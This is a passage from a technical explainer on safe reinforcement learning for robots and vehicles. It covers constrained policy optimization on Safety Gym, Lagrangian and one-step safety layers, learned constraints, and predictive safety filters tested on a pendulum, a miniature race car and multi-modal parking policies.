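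Here R is the reward, C the cost and D the budget. E is the average over all possible outcomes under the policy π. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Safety Gym combines all violations into one cost and sums it over the 1,000 steps without discounting.

The constraint accounts for delayed effects because the cost is summed over time. If the braking car accelerates for one step at 42 metres and 20 m/s, a crash becomes certain. If a crash has a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, accelerating has an expected later cost of 1, while coasting and then braking fully has a cost of 0. A learner with accurate estimates of later cost would avoid accelerating without being given the formula d ≥ v²/10, but it would have to learn the braking distance from crashes.

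Designers could also subtract a fixed fine from the reward for each violation. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the problem with a car that earns money for trips and pays for collisions. Suppose a careful car completes 5 trips a day without collisions, while a reckless one completes 8 but has a collision every other day. At 10 dollars a trip, the reckless car earns more whenever the fine is below 60 dollars. If the fare doubles, so does that threshold. With a budget, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

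Achiam and colleagues saw how much the size of a fixed penalty can matter when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot earned high rewards but had very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

### Lagrangian training

Lagrangian training adjusts the fine automatically. It replaces the constrained problem with a search for a policy π and a multiplier λ ≥ 0 that solve

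max over π, min over λ of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − D).

The algorithm first runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures its reward and cost. It then changes the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost. Finally it updates the multiplier,

λ ← max(0, λ + a(J_C(π) − D)),

where a is a small step size, and starts again. With a = 0.01 and a budget of 25, a batch with an average cost of 60 raises λ by 0.35. A later batch with an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05.

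The multiplier λ adjusts only after the cost has changed, so policies during training can exceed the budget even if the final one does not. In the circle task, Achiam and colleagues found that the robot roughly kept to its budget until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. The cost then rose faster than λ. Starting with a very large λ prevented violations in simpler tasks but could reduce the reward substantially.

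### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, to keep every policy during training close to the budget. The difficulty is that the algorithm must predict the cost of a new policy from data that it gathered with the old one. CPO uses the cost advantage A_C(x, u), which is the extra later cost, on average, of taking action u in state x compared with following the old policy there. With a reward advantage A defined in the same way, each update from the old policy π_k solves

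maximize E[A(x, u)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(x, u)]/(1 − γ) ≤ D

and average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ.

The averages run over states that the old policy visits and actions that the new policy would take there. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and the limit δ defines a "trust region" in which the prediction is reasonably accurate. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes in its account of the method, the estimated reward has the same value and gradient as the true reward at the old policy. Its error therefore grows only as the new policy moves away.

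This problem still takes too much computation to solve exactly for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so CPO approximates the reward and the cost by linear functions of the parameters and the divergence by a quadratic one. The resulting problem is convex and can be solved through a much smaller one, with one variable for each constraint and one for the trust region. The algorithm then shortens the proposed step until estimates from the data show that it satisfies both conditions. If no step within the trust region can meet the budget, CPO uses that update only to reduce the cost.

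The method comes with a bound on how far a new policy can exceed the budget:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ D + √(2δ) γ ε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400ε. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound says nothing once ε reaches about 0.07. The practical algorithm also adds approximation errors that the bound leaves out. The evidence that CPO respects a budget is therefore mostly experimental.

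In most of their own experiments, Achiam and colleagues also increased the cost before a violation occurred, which the plain 0-or-1 signal does not do. They trained a model to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and added this probability to the cost.

### Results in 2019 and since

Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO), each with and without a Lagrangian multiplier. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. The table gives averages over all 18 environments and three runs of each, relative to plain PPO, which ignores the cost.

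| Algorithm | Reward after training | Cost above the budget after training | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods almost met the budget but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept more of the reward but stayed well over the budget, which contradicts the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues attribute this to CPO's approximation errors and infer that the new environments were harder than the old ones. They also left out the failure predictor, though CPO nearly met its budget without one in the 2017 experiments. They tuned all the algorithms by hand and warn that the scores may not show the best each can do.

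Doggo was the hardest case. It learned to run when trained without constraints, but learned almost nothing useful once they were added. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO earned 0% and 5% of plain PPO's reward, respectively.

Researchers at Peking University released a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. It keeps the navigation tasks and adds more robots, speed limits, multi-robot tasks, and camera observations. It keeps reward and cost separate, so the same algorithms run on it.

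Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 likewise keeps the budget and changes how the algorithm enforces it. *CSPO* (2026) describes C-TRPO, a 2025 method that builds the constraint into the trust region. C-TRPO measures the distance between two policies in a way that depends on the cost, which makes its steps more conservative near the budget limit. Like CPO, it switches to reducing cost alone when the current policy is over budget. Such changes can bring a policy closer to its budget without altering what the budget permits.

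### Rare disasters and late crashes

A budget on expected cost permits rare disasters. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per episode, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. Safety Gym's budget of 25 also permits very different policies. A policy that spends 25 steps of every episode clipping the edges of hazards has an expected cost of 25, and so does one that stays clear of hazards in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining episode inside one.

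Ray and colleagues list some stricter forms of constraint. One limits the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, and another limits the average cost over a chosen share of episodes, such as the worst 2.5%. The average over that 2.5% is 25 for the policy that clips the edges and 1,000 for the other policy. An algorithm that enforces such a constraint has to estimate that probability or average from the few bad episodes in its data.

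One alternative is a budget of zero. Since costs are never negative, a policy with an expected cost of zero has no chance of a violation. Without disturbances, such a policy exists exactly when the machine starts in the maximal safe set, so the problem has the same solution as a hard constraint. However, training does not reliably find such a policy. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the budget to zero for CPO and Lagrangian PPO on eight tasks they built in Safety Gym. Both methods still had violations in every task. With four larger hazards, CPO's final cost was 33% of plain PPO's, and Lagrangian PPO's was 58%. With a single small hazard, neither did better than plain PPO, probably because violations were too rare for the policy to learn much from them.

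Discounting causes a different problem by making late harm count for less. At γ = 0.99, a crash 200 steps away is weighted by 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A policy that crashes in every episode, but never before step 230, has a discounted cost of at most about 0.099, so it satisfies a budget of 0.1.

The effect also depends on how often the controller makes decisions. The braking car's crash comes 3.4 seconds after the fatal acceleration. At ten decisions a second, that is 34 steps, and the crash counts for 0.71, compared with only 0.03 at a hundred decisions a second. Safety Gym's official score avoids this by leaving out the discount, but algorithms often discount during training. Zhao and colleagues used 0.99 for all their methods.

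### Corrections that look one step ahead

Some researchers add a safety filter instead of relying on the policy to learn the constraint. Dalal and colleagues proposed a simple one, called a safety layer, in 2018. It starts from data collected beforehand, to which it fits a model of the form

c(next state) ≈ c(x) + g(x)·u,

where g(x) states how strongly each part of the action changes the cost. If the predicted cost is too high, the layer computes the closest action that brings it down. Because the model is linear in u, the answer is a simple formula.

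This works when the action affects the cost within one step, but it fails for the braking car when c is based on distance. At 20 m/s and 0.1 seconds per step, the difference between full acceleration and full braking changes the distance at the next step by only 4 centimetres. The layer would accept any action until the car is about 2 metres from the wall, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. The barrier on distance alone failed for the same reason.

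Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of layer on their eight tasks. Its final cost was between 69% and 108% of the cost of plain PPO, which has no protection. They give two reasons for this result. The linear model was inaccurate for the simulator's strongly nonlinear dynamics, and when the designer defines a cost directly, the robot may have no action that lowers it. They illustrate the second problem with one randomly chosen unsafe state, in which no action would have reduced the distance-based measure at the next step.

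### Learning the boundary by failing

A learner without a model has to find out from experience which actions lead to failure. Standard algorithms that discard old data have to keep experiencing unsafe events to keep learning about them, which Ray and colleagues call a fundamental limit of these algorithms.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, ask which failures a learner needs to know about. They consider a fixed policy and a filter that replaces each forbidden action with the closest permitted one. The filter must permit the safe action closest to the policy's proposal and forbid every fatal action that is at least as close, since it might otherwise choose a fatal one. They call these fatal actions the critical set. They prove that a filter that permits the closest safe actions corrects the policy perfectly from every state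 in the maximal safe set if and only if it forbids the whole critical set, so errors about other actions don't matter.

In the car at 42 metres and 20 m/s, every acceleration above 0 is fatal. If the policy proposes 1 m/s², the closest safe action is 0, which is 1 away. The critical set then contains the accelerations above 0 and up to 2. Wrongly labelling 2.5 as safe does no harm, because the filter would still choose 0, which is closer to the proposal. If the policy proposes braking at 2 m/s², the critical set is empty in this state, and the learner needs no information about the fatal accelerations.

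A learner therefore does not have to explore every way to fail, because following the policy and correcting it with the current estimate of the constraint already leads to the failures that matter. Massiani and colleagues tried this on a simulated hovering craft with one state variable and one action. The craft failed four times in 20 short episodes, the last time in episode 15. The learned constraint missed 43% of the safe state-action pairs, but the corrected actions differed from the ideal ones by an average of only 2% of the action range.

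The result reduces failures but does not eliminate them, and four crashes would be too many for a car. It also assumes a fixed policy. In reinforcement learning, the critical set changes as the policy changes, so an error that was harmless under an earlier policy may matter under the current one. Massiani and colleagues leave open how many more samples a changing policy requires.

### When the designer cannot write the cost

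So far the designer has known what counts as a violation. But "do not drive in a way that frightens passengers" is harder to program than "do not enter the circle". Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that it only moves the problem of specifying goals from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from people can also learn costs. They also expect a learned cost to be easier to reuse, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

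One way to identify safety constraints is to observe an expert. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is on the shorter route, which earns more reward, but the expert takes the upper bridge because a lion occupies the lower one. The simulator does not include the lion, but a learner can still infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge because the expert gave up reward to avoid it.

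The method trains a policy to earn the known reward under the current estimate of the constraint. It then trains a classifier to permit the states and actions in the expert's data and forbid those that only the policy visits, and repeats both steps. An extra term in the training objective favours forbidding as little as possible. The method assumes that the designer knows the reward, and that the expert pursues it well and never breaks the constraint. If the expert took a detour by mistake, the classifier would learn to forbid the direct route.

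Demonstrations also mix the rule with the expert's way of obeying it. A careful driver never drives at 20 m/s when 30 metres from a wall, even though a reward for speed would favour doing so, so the classifier may learn to forbid that state. That constraint is useful for the same car because it captures part of the safe set. It would be too strict for a car with better brakes and too lax for one with worse brakes. Anwar and colleagues report that their constraints transferred to robots with different bodies, which is most plausible where the constraint concerns a place, like the bridge.

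Comparisons are cheaper to collect than demonstrations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), people see two trajectories, choose the better one and label each as safe or unsafe. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory 1 is

σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁),

where Ĉ₁ and Ĉ₂ are the estimated total costs and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

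Checking a policy against a budget requires knowing the size of its costs, but comparisons mainly reveal their order. Suppose that nine trajectories have a true cost of 1 each and a tenth has a cost of 91, so the average is 10 and exceeds a budget of 5. A model that assigns 11 to the tenth ranks all of them correctly, but its average is 2, so a dangerous policy passes. Li and colleagues argue that real safety costs often look like this, because one collision tends to lead to others. They therefore train the model to place unsafe trajectories above the threshold by a margin δ. They prove that this gives the estimated costs a heavier upper tail than the standard method does, but not that the tail has the right weight, which depends on the choice of δ.

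In both of these methods, the cost of a step depends only on the present state and action, but harm can also depend on the past. A motor may tolerate full power for ten seconds but not for sixty, and if the state does not include the motor's temperature, no rule about the present state can express this limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) train a recurrent neural network on trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. The network carries a summary of the past from step to step and gives each step a probability of being safe. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. The policy also receives the summary as an input, and Low and Kumar found that a policy without it could not fully comply with the constraint.

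This method needs a labelled collection of trajectories, including unsafe ones, before safe training begins. Low and Kumar obtained theirs by recording an ordinary learner that ignored safety. That is acceptable in a simulator, but with real motors it would mean burning out several first. The method also multiplies the safety probabilities of the steps, so a long trajectory can get a low probability even when each step is very likely to be safe. If each of 1,000 steps has a 0.999 probability of being safe, the trajectory gets only 0.37.

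### A safe set on the same benchmark

Zhao and colleagues approach Safety Gym from the tradition of safe sets. Their implicit safe set algorithm corrects the actions of a PPO policy with a one-step check, as the layer by Dalal and colleagues does, but it checks a different quantity. For each obstacle at distance d, they define a safety index, which in the version used for the experiments is

φ = σ + d_min − d − k·(rate of change of d),

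where d_min is the minimum allowed distance, σ is a margin and k is a positive constant. The index must stay at or below zero. A robot that approaches an obstacle quickly has a high index even when it is still far away, so one step is enough to see whether an action makes matters worse.

The designer must choose k large enough that some available action always keeps the index within its limit. In the rule for very short time steps, k must be at least the top speed divided by the maximum braking. The braking car, with a top speed of 20 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², therefore needs k of at least 4. With k = 4 and no margin, the condition becomes d ≥ 4v, the same conservative gap that the high-order barrier function required. Larger values of k reduced the reward in the experiments.

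The set has an explicit formula, but the algorithm is called "implicit" because it needs no equations for the dynamics. When the policy proposes an action, the algorithm runs a simulator one step ahead and computes the next index. If the index is too high, it tries other actions along several random directions, doubling the distance from the original action until it finds a safe one. It then locates the edge of the safe action set by repeated halving and picks the safe action it found closest to the original. If all directions fail, it searches a grid of actions.

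In all eight tasks with the Point robot, the policy committed no violations during or after training. Its reward averaged 95% of that of CPO, Lagrangian PPO and the one-step layer, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. The loss of reward varied with the task, and when the robot had to push a box among four hazards, it earned 27% less than plain PPO. The method also kept Doggo free of violations in a task with one hazard.

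The comparison is uneven because the other methods learn from trial and error, while this one can test each action in the simulator before taking it. The experiments ran in that same simulator, so its predictions were exact. Zhao and colleagues leave errors in a learned simulator to future work. The proof also assumes that the robot moves in a plane, that it can produce any acceleration and turning rate within its limits, and that only one obstacle at a time is close enough to matter. Speed is another limitation. Without parallel computing, a correction took about 0.08 seconds for Point and 0.46 seconds for Doggo, nearly all of it spent on simulation.

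## Pendulum, quadrotor and race car: the predictive safety filter

Zhao and colleagues' filter checks one step ahead, so it depends on an index that the designer works out in advance. A predictive safety filter looks further ahead. It accepts an action only if it can find a complete plan that starts with this action, breaks no rule and ends in a terminal set. The designer has to supply a model of the machine and a small terminal set, but no formula for the larger safe set around it. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger of ETH Zurich developed the method in two 2018 papers. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* covers machines with linear dynamics, and *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* extends the filter to nonlinear ones.

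### The optimization problem

At step k the filter receives the measured state x(k) and the action u_L that the learned policy proposes. It then looks for a plan of N actions, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that solves the following problem:

minimize ‖u₀ − u_L‖

subject to

(1) x₀ = x(k)

(2) xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for i = 0, …, N−1

(3) h(xᵢ, uᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, …, N−1

(4) x_N lies in the terminal set.

The objective measures how far the first planned action is from the proposal. Condition 1 starts the plan at the current state, and condition 2 makes it follow the model. Condition 3 applies the stated rules and the hardware limits at every planned step. Condition 4 covers the time after the plan ends by requiring the plan to finish in the terminal set, where the designer already has a terminal controller that keeps the machine without breaking a rule.

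The filter applies u₀, measures the new state and solves the problem again. If the proposal can begin a valid plan, the minimum is zero and the filter applies the proposal unchanged. Otherwise it applies the closest action that can begin one.

The later actions do not appear in the objective and may have nothing to do with the task. A plan for a car might be one step of the policy's acceleration followed by an emergency stop. As long as the policy drives sensibly, the car never carries out the stop.

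For linear dynamics and linear constraints, the problem is a quadratic program. For nonlinear dynamics it is no longer convex, as Schoellig and colleagues note, so a solver may return a plan that is not the best. Such a plan is still safe if it meets all four conditions, but it changes the proposal more than necessary.

### Why there is always a next plan

The filter is of little use without recursive feasibility, the guarantee that after accepting an action it can still find a valid plan one step later. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) give the standard proof in *Predictive control barrier functions*, assuming an exact model.

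Suppose that at step k the filter finds the actions u₀*, …, u*_{N−1}, which lead through the states x₁*, …, x*_N. It applies u₀*, and because the model is exact, the machine arrives at x₁*. From there, one possible plan is

u₁*, u₂*, …, u*_{N−1}, κ(x*_N),

where κ is the terminal controller. The first N−1 actions are the rest of the old plan, which broke no rule. They bring the machine to x*_N in the terminal set, and κ then keeps it there for one more step. The new plan therefore meets all four conditions. The policy's next proposal cannot change this, because it appears only in the objective. The same argument applies at every later step.

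The states from which a valid plan exists therefore form a safe set, although nobody has written it down. With an exact model, this is the set obtained by growing the terminal set from the inside N times. The filter can test whether a state belongs to the set without using a grid. For a machine with ten state variables and four motors, a 50-step plan involves only 200 action values and 500 predicted state values. However, a computer has to solve the planning problem again at every decision.

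### What the filter does when the optimization fails

The proof needs a terminal set that the machine never leaves under κ. In both 2018 papers, Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that the terminal controller satisfy the constraints forever once the machine has entered the terminal set. The controller may let the machine leave the set again. Such sets are easier to find. However, the action appended to the old plan may now leave the machine outside the terminal set, so the optimization can fail even when the machine is in no danger.

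In the nonlinear version, the filter then tries again with a plan of N−1 steps. If the model is exact, such a plan must exist, because the remaining steps of the last plan form one. If the full problem fails again at the next step, the filter tries N−2 steps, and so on. When no steps are left, the machine has reached the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. As soon as a full plan exists again, the filter returns to normal operation. The linear version follows the stored plan and corrects for any deviation, instead of solving a shorter problem.

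The weaker condition also allows the terminal set to grow during operation. Every state from which the filter has found a valid plan is safe. If the optimization problem is convex, all the states between them are safe too, and the designer can add the whole region to the terminal set. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's simulation of a mass on a spring, which used a ten-step horizon, the terminal set covered a significant part of the state space after 115 steps.

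### How far ahead the plan has to look

The braking car shows how the horizon limits the implicit safe set. Let the terminal set contain the states in which the car has stopped without passing the wall. Full braking reduces the speed by 0.5 m/s in each step of 0.1 seconds, so a plan with N = 20 steps can reduce it by at most 10 m/s. The filter therefore rejects every state above 10 m/s, even with a kilometre of free road ahead. It also never lets the car accelerate past 9.5 m/s, because only 19 steps remain for braking after the first action.

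With N = 50, the car at 42 metres and 20 m/s has enough steps to stop, so only the distance matters. The first action can begin a valid plan if the next state satisfies d ≥ v²/10. This is the same condition as in the hand calculation, and it again gives u ≤ 0.

| Horizon N | Highest speed from which a plan exists | Accelerations accepted at 42 m and 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 m/s | none |
| 40 | 20 m/s | only full braking |
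| 41 | 20.5 m/s | from full braking to coasting |
| 50 | 25 m/s | from full braking to coasting |

For a horizon N, the implicit safe set consists of the states with d ≥ v²/10 and v ≤ 0.5N. The first condition alone defines the maximal safe set, and the second adds a speed limit that rises with the horizon. A short horizon therefore makes the filter conservative but not unsafe.

A larger terminal set has a similar effect. Suppose the designer knows that all states with v ≤ 10 and d ≥ v²/10 are safe, and uses them as the terminal set. A plan of 20 steps then only has to slow the car to 10 m/s, so the car can start at 20 m/s.

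For the car, the filter only reproduces a one-line formula. It saves more work on a quadrotor, which has to tilt before it can brake. Suppose a quadrotor can accelerate horizontally at up to 5 m/s² in either direction. Tilting from one extreme to the other takes half a second, during which its acceleration changes at a constant rate. If it flies towards a tree at 10 m/s while leaning fully forward, it travels 5.2 metres before it is braking at full strength. It then needs another 10 metres to reach a level hover, for a total of 15.2 metres, compared with 10 for the car.

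The designer of a predictive filter does not have to derive this distance, because the solver finds the manoeuvre given the tilt limits as constraints and hovering states as the terminal set. The manoeuvre takes 2.6 seconds, so at ten decisions a second the horizon must be at least 27 steps.

### Model error: tubes and tightened constraints

A real machine does not arrive exactly at x₁*, so the rest of the old plan may no longer be valid. The filter has to allow for this difference, and for linear machines Wabersich and Zeilinger do this with tube-based predictive control.

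Consider a robot on a rail that must stay within 1 metre of the centre and can move at most 0.5 metres per step. Each move has an error w of up to 0.1 metres:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k).

The filter plans for a nominal robot without errors, which has position z and makes the move v. The real robot corrects half of its deviation from the plan at each step, so u = v − 0.5(x − z). The deviation e = x − z then follows

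e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + w(k).

If e starts within 0.2 metres, it stays within that bound. The real robot therefore stays in a tube that extends 0.2 metres to either side of the plan, and its corrections never exceed 0.1 metres. If the plan keeps z within 0.8 metres and v within 0.4, the real robot stays within the original limits of 1 and 0.5.

In the mass-on-a-spring simulation, the model's mass, spring and damper values were 20% off. Wabersich and Zeilinger computed a tube from 600 measurements and put the probability that it covered the real errors at 0.97. The proposed actions came from a signal designed to yield informative data. Without the filter, this signal broke the constraints within the first few steps. The filter kept the system within them and changed the signal only near the edge of the safe set.

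The correction rule, here the factor 0.5, is the same for every plan, which can make the filter overly cautious. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) therefore optimizes the rule together with the plan at each step. For linear machines, the problem is still a quadratic program, but a larger one. Optimizing the rule enlarges the safe set, and the filter intervenes less often and less strongly.

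Leeman and colleagues also describe a version that needs no optimization while the machine runs. The designer computes a backup controller and a safe set with a simple shape in advance. The machine may leave this set, but the backup controller brings it back within the horizon without breaking a rule, for any disturbance within the bounds. This version is more conservative than the one that plans online.

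For nonlinear machines, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints step by step along the plan. At planned step i, each limit shrinks by the fraction

εᵢ = ε(1 − ρ^{i/2})/(1 − ρ^{1/2}).

Here ε is the margin at the first predicted state, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how fast a controller could steer the machine back to a planned trajectory, with smaller values for faster corrections. The margin grows along the plan because step i+1 of the current plan becomes step i of the next one, where the required margin is smaller. The difference leaves room to correct the error that has occurred in the meantime, so a corrected version of the old plan remains valid as long as the error is small enough.

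These margins add up over the steps of a plan. In their pendulum experiment, Wabersich and Zeilinger use ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, which shrinks the terminal set by 38% at the end of a 20-step plan. With the same values, the terminal set of a 58-step plan would be empty. A longer horizon can therefore make a filter with an uncertain model more conservative, whereas it only helped the braking car, whose model was exact.

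### Learning to swing up a pendulum

When the model is learned from data, the size of its error is uncertain, so the guarantee becomes probabilistic. A common tool is the Gaussian process, a regression method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows with distance from the data. Koller and colleagues had already combined a Gaussian process with a safe terminal set in a predictive controller, and Wabersich and Zeilinger compare their terminal set to that one. Unlike a filter, which can protect any policy, a predictive controller of that kind has to do the task itself.

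The nonlinear filter needs a bound on the model error that holds at every step simultaneously, with a chosen probability p. This is much stricter than a bound for a single step. At 20 decisions a second, a bound that fails once in a thousand steps would fail about 72 times an hour. Wabersich and Zeilinger show how to obtain a suitable bound from an estimate of the model's parameters. A Gaussian process also provides one if the true dynamics meet a mathematical regularity condition.

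The filter then adds a fifth condition to the optimization problem, requiring the possible model error to stay below a fixed level at every step of the plan. Plans therefore avoid regions where the model is poor. As the machine gathers data near the edge of a well-modeled region, the uncertainty there falls and plans can reach further.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the machine then satisfies all constraints at all times with probability at least p. The proof assumes that the filter finds a valid plan at the start, that the terminal controller is safe, and that the bound on the error holds. It also assumes that the machine can steer back to nearby trajectories and that the permitted error is small enough for the chosen margins. The theorem shows that a small enough error level exists. To find it, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest lowering the level until every simulation with randomly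 drawn models satisfies the constraints. An engineer who does this relies on the sampled simulations as well as the proof.

In the pendulum experiment, a learner has to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180. The motor delivers at most 0.6 newton metres, but holding the pendulum horizontal would take 0.74, so the learner has to build up momentum. The angle must stay between −60 and 185 degrees, which leaves only 5 degrees for overshooting the top.

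The filter plans 20 steps of 0.05 seconds each. Its terminal set contains the states in which the pendulum is within 30 degrees of hanging straight down and moving at no more than 30 degrees per second. The terminal controller switches the motor off. The pendulum can then leave the terminal set, because if it is released at 30 degrees, it swings through the bottom faster than 30 degrees per second, but it stays far from the limits.

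The model started with only a little data from around the hanging position. The learner applied full torque in one direction, then in the other, and searched at random for the best switching time. New data improved the model after each 3.5-second episode. After eight episodes, the pendulum reached the upright position, having broken no constraints. The filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the constraints.

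This example has only one learning run, so it cannot test the probability p. The model also does not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. It combines powers of the angle, speed and torque, which cannot exactly reproduce the sine curve of gravity's true effect. Schoellig and colleagues warn that this kind of regression becomes overconfident when its terms do not fit the true dynamics. The filter would then plan through regions that it wrongly treats as well known.

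### Recovery from an unexpected disturbance

A gust of wind or a collision can push a machine into a state from which no valid plan of any length exists. The optimization then returns no action when the machine most needs one. Engineers often respond with soft constraints, which replace h ≤ 0 with h ≤ ξ and add a penalty on the violation ξ to the objective. According to Schoellig and colleagues, a large enough linear penalty leaves the solution of a convex problem unchanged whenever the original constraints can be satisfied.

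Softening the constraints ensures that the solver finds a plan, but not that the machine returns to a state from which a valid plan exists. Suppose the best plan violates a constraint at its fifth step. At the next decision, the rest of that plan violates the same constraint by the same amount at its fourth step, so the total violation might not fall.

Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this with an additional optimization problem, whose minimum they call a predictive control barrier function:

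P(x) = minimum of aξ_N + Σ ξᵢ

subject to c(xᵢ) ≤ −Δᵢ + ξᵢ for i = 0, …, N−1, and b(x_N) ≤ ξ_N.

All the violations ξ must be zero or positive, and the plan must follow the model and stay within the hardware limits. The function c defines the state constraints, and a is a large weight. The margin Δᵢ starts at zero and increases along the plan. The function b is a control barrier function for the terminal set, with the sign reversed so it is positive outside the set.

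The increasing margins solve the problem of the constant total. When a planned violation moves from the fifth step to the fourth, the required margin falls, and the violation falls with it. If the plan does not reach the terminal set, the barrier function b ensures that one more step brings the end of the plan closer to that set. For a large enough weight a, P(x) therefore falls from step to step and approaches zero, the value at which a plan without violations exists. The filter first computes the smallest possible violations, then picks the action closest to the proposal that does not require larger violations. The first computation depends only on the state, so it can run while the learned policy computes its proposal.

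Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method in simulation on a car that must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its lane. They started the car from the most extreme states in the region the theorem covers, and all the runs they show returned to the safe set. The theorem assumes an exact model and no further disturbances during the recovery.

The machine still breaks the rule until it recovers. That may be acceptable for the edge of a lane or a temperature limit, but not for a wall. If the braking car had accelerated for one step when it was 42 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, a filter with soft constraints would brake as hard as possible and plan to stop 1.2 metres past the wall.

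### A miniature race car

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, applied the filter to a real 1:28 scale remote-controlled car on a track 80 centimetres wide. The car's front corners must stay within the edges of the track. The model has six state variables and includes nonlinear tyre forces, which matter when a car corners near its limits. The filter runs 80 times a second and plans 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead.

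Tearle and colleagues use a terminal set in which the car keeps driving. If the set required a standstill, the filter would accept only speeds from which the car could stop in 0.75 seconds. Their set contains the states in which the car is close to following the centre line at a fixed speed, and a linear controller for steering and throttle keeps the car in the set. They computed one controller and one ellipsoid-shaped set for 21 curvatures, from sharp left to sharp right. They then used the nonlinear model to search from 1,000 random starting points for a state and a curvature from which the car would leave the set, and found none.

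The theoretical guarantee does not fully apply to this car, so the case for the filter's safety on the track depends on the experiments. The search could have missed a counterexample. The terminal set is invariant only while the track's curvature stays constant, but the curvature jumps wherever two segments meet. Tearle and colleagues observed that the controller handles these jumps in practice. They also made the track edges and the terminal set soft constraints, so that the solver would always return a plan.

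In the first experiment, a person drove the car with a joystick, normally for part of a lap, and the filter passed the commands on almost unchanged. Then the driver deliberately failed to turn into corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter changed both the steering and the throttle, and the car stayed on the track throughout.

In the second experiment, a neural network learned to race by imitating an expert, a predictive controller that maximizes progress along the track. The training method, DAgger, lets the network drive, then adds the states it visited to the training data, each labelled with the expert's preferred action. Since the expert labels these states afterwards, it can use a longer horizon than it could in real time. But the method requires a half-trained network to drive the real car, so the filter is needed to keep the car safe. In the first episode, the network tried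 to cut corners and the filter intervened repeatedly. By the fourth or fifth episode, the network drove close to the expert's line with almost no major interventions.

The experiments show that a computer can solve the nonlinear problem fast enough for aggressive driving. Tearle and colleagues show individual laps rather than many repeated runs, so the failure rate remains unknown.

### Policies that propose several plans

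Many learned policies produce several possible actions instead of a single best one. A policy for parking may assign one probability to a space on the left and another to a space on the right. If an obstacle blocks the most likely plan, a filter that stays close to that plan can get stuck, keeping the car safe but never parking it.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, change the objective to deal with this. They treat the policy's M candidate trajectories as the centres of a probability distribution and look for the most likely trajectory that satisfies the constraints:

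minimize −log Σ αₘ 𝒩(x; μₘ, Σₘ).

Here x is the whole planned trajectory, αₘ is the weight of candidate m, and 𝒩(x; μₘ, Σₘ) is a bell-shaped density centered on the candidate μₘ with spread Σₘ. A trajectory scores well if it lies close to any candidate with a substantial weight. The average of "left" and "right" scores badly when the two are far apart, because it is close to neither. If an obstacle blocks the preferred candidate, another can become the best choice without a separate rule for switching.

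Jun and Joa tested this in a simulated car park with four spaces, with one reinforcement-learning policy for each space. In 50 scenarios, a wall blocked the side the policy initially favoured, and in another 50 that side was open. They compared their filter with one that follows only the most likely plan and one that filters all four plans separately and picks the best result. The table shows how many of the 50 runs ended in a parking space.

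| Preferred side | Horizon | Most likely plan only | Four plans filtered separately | Four plans in one objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 1 second | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Blocked | 2 seconds | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open | 1 second | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Open | 2 seconds | 50 | 17 | 49 |

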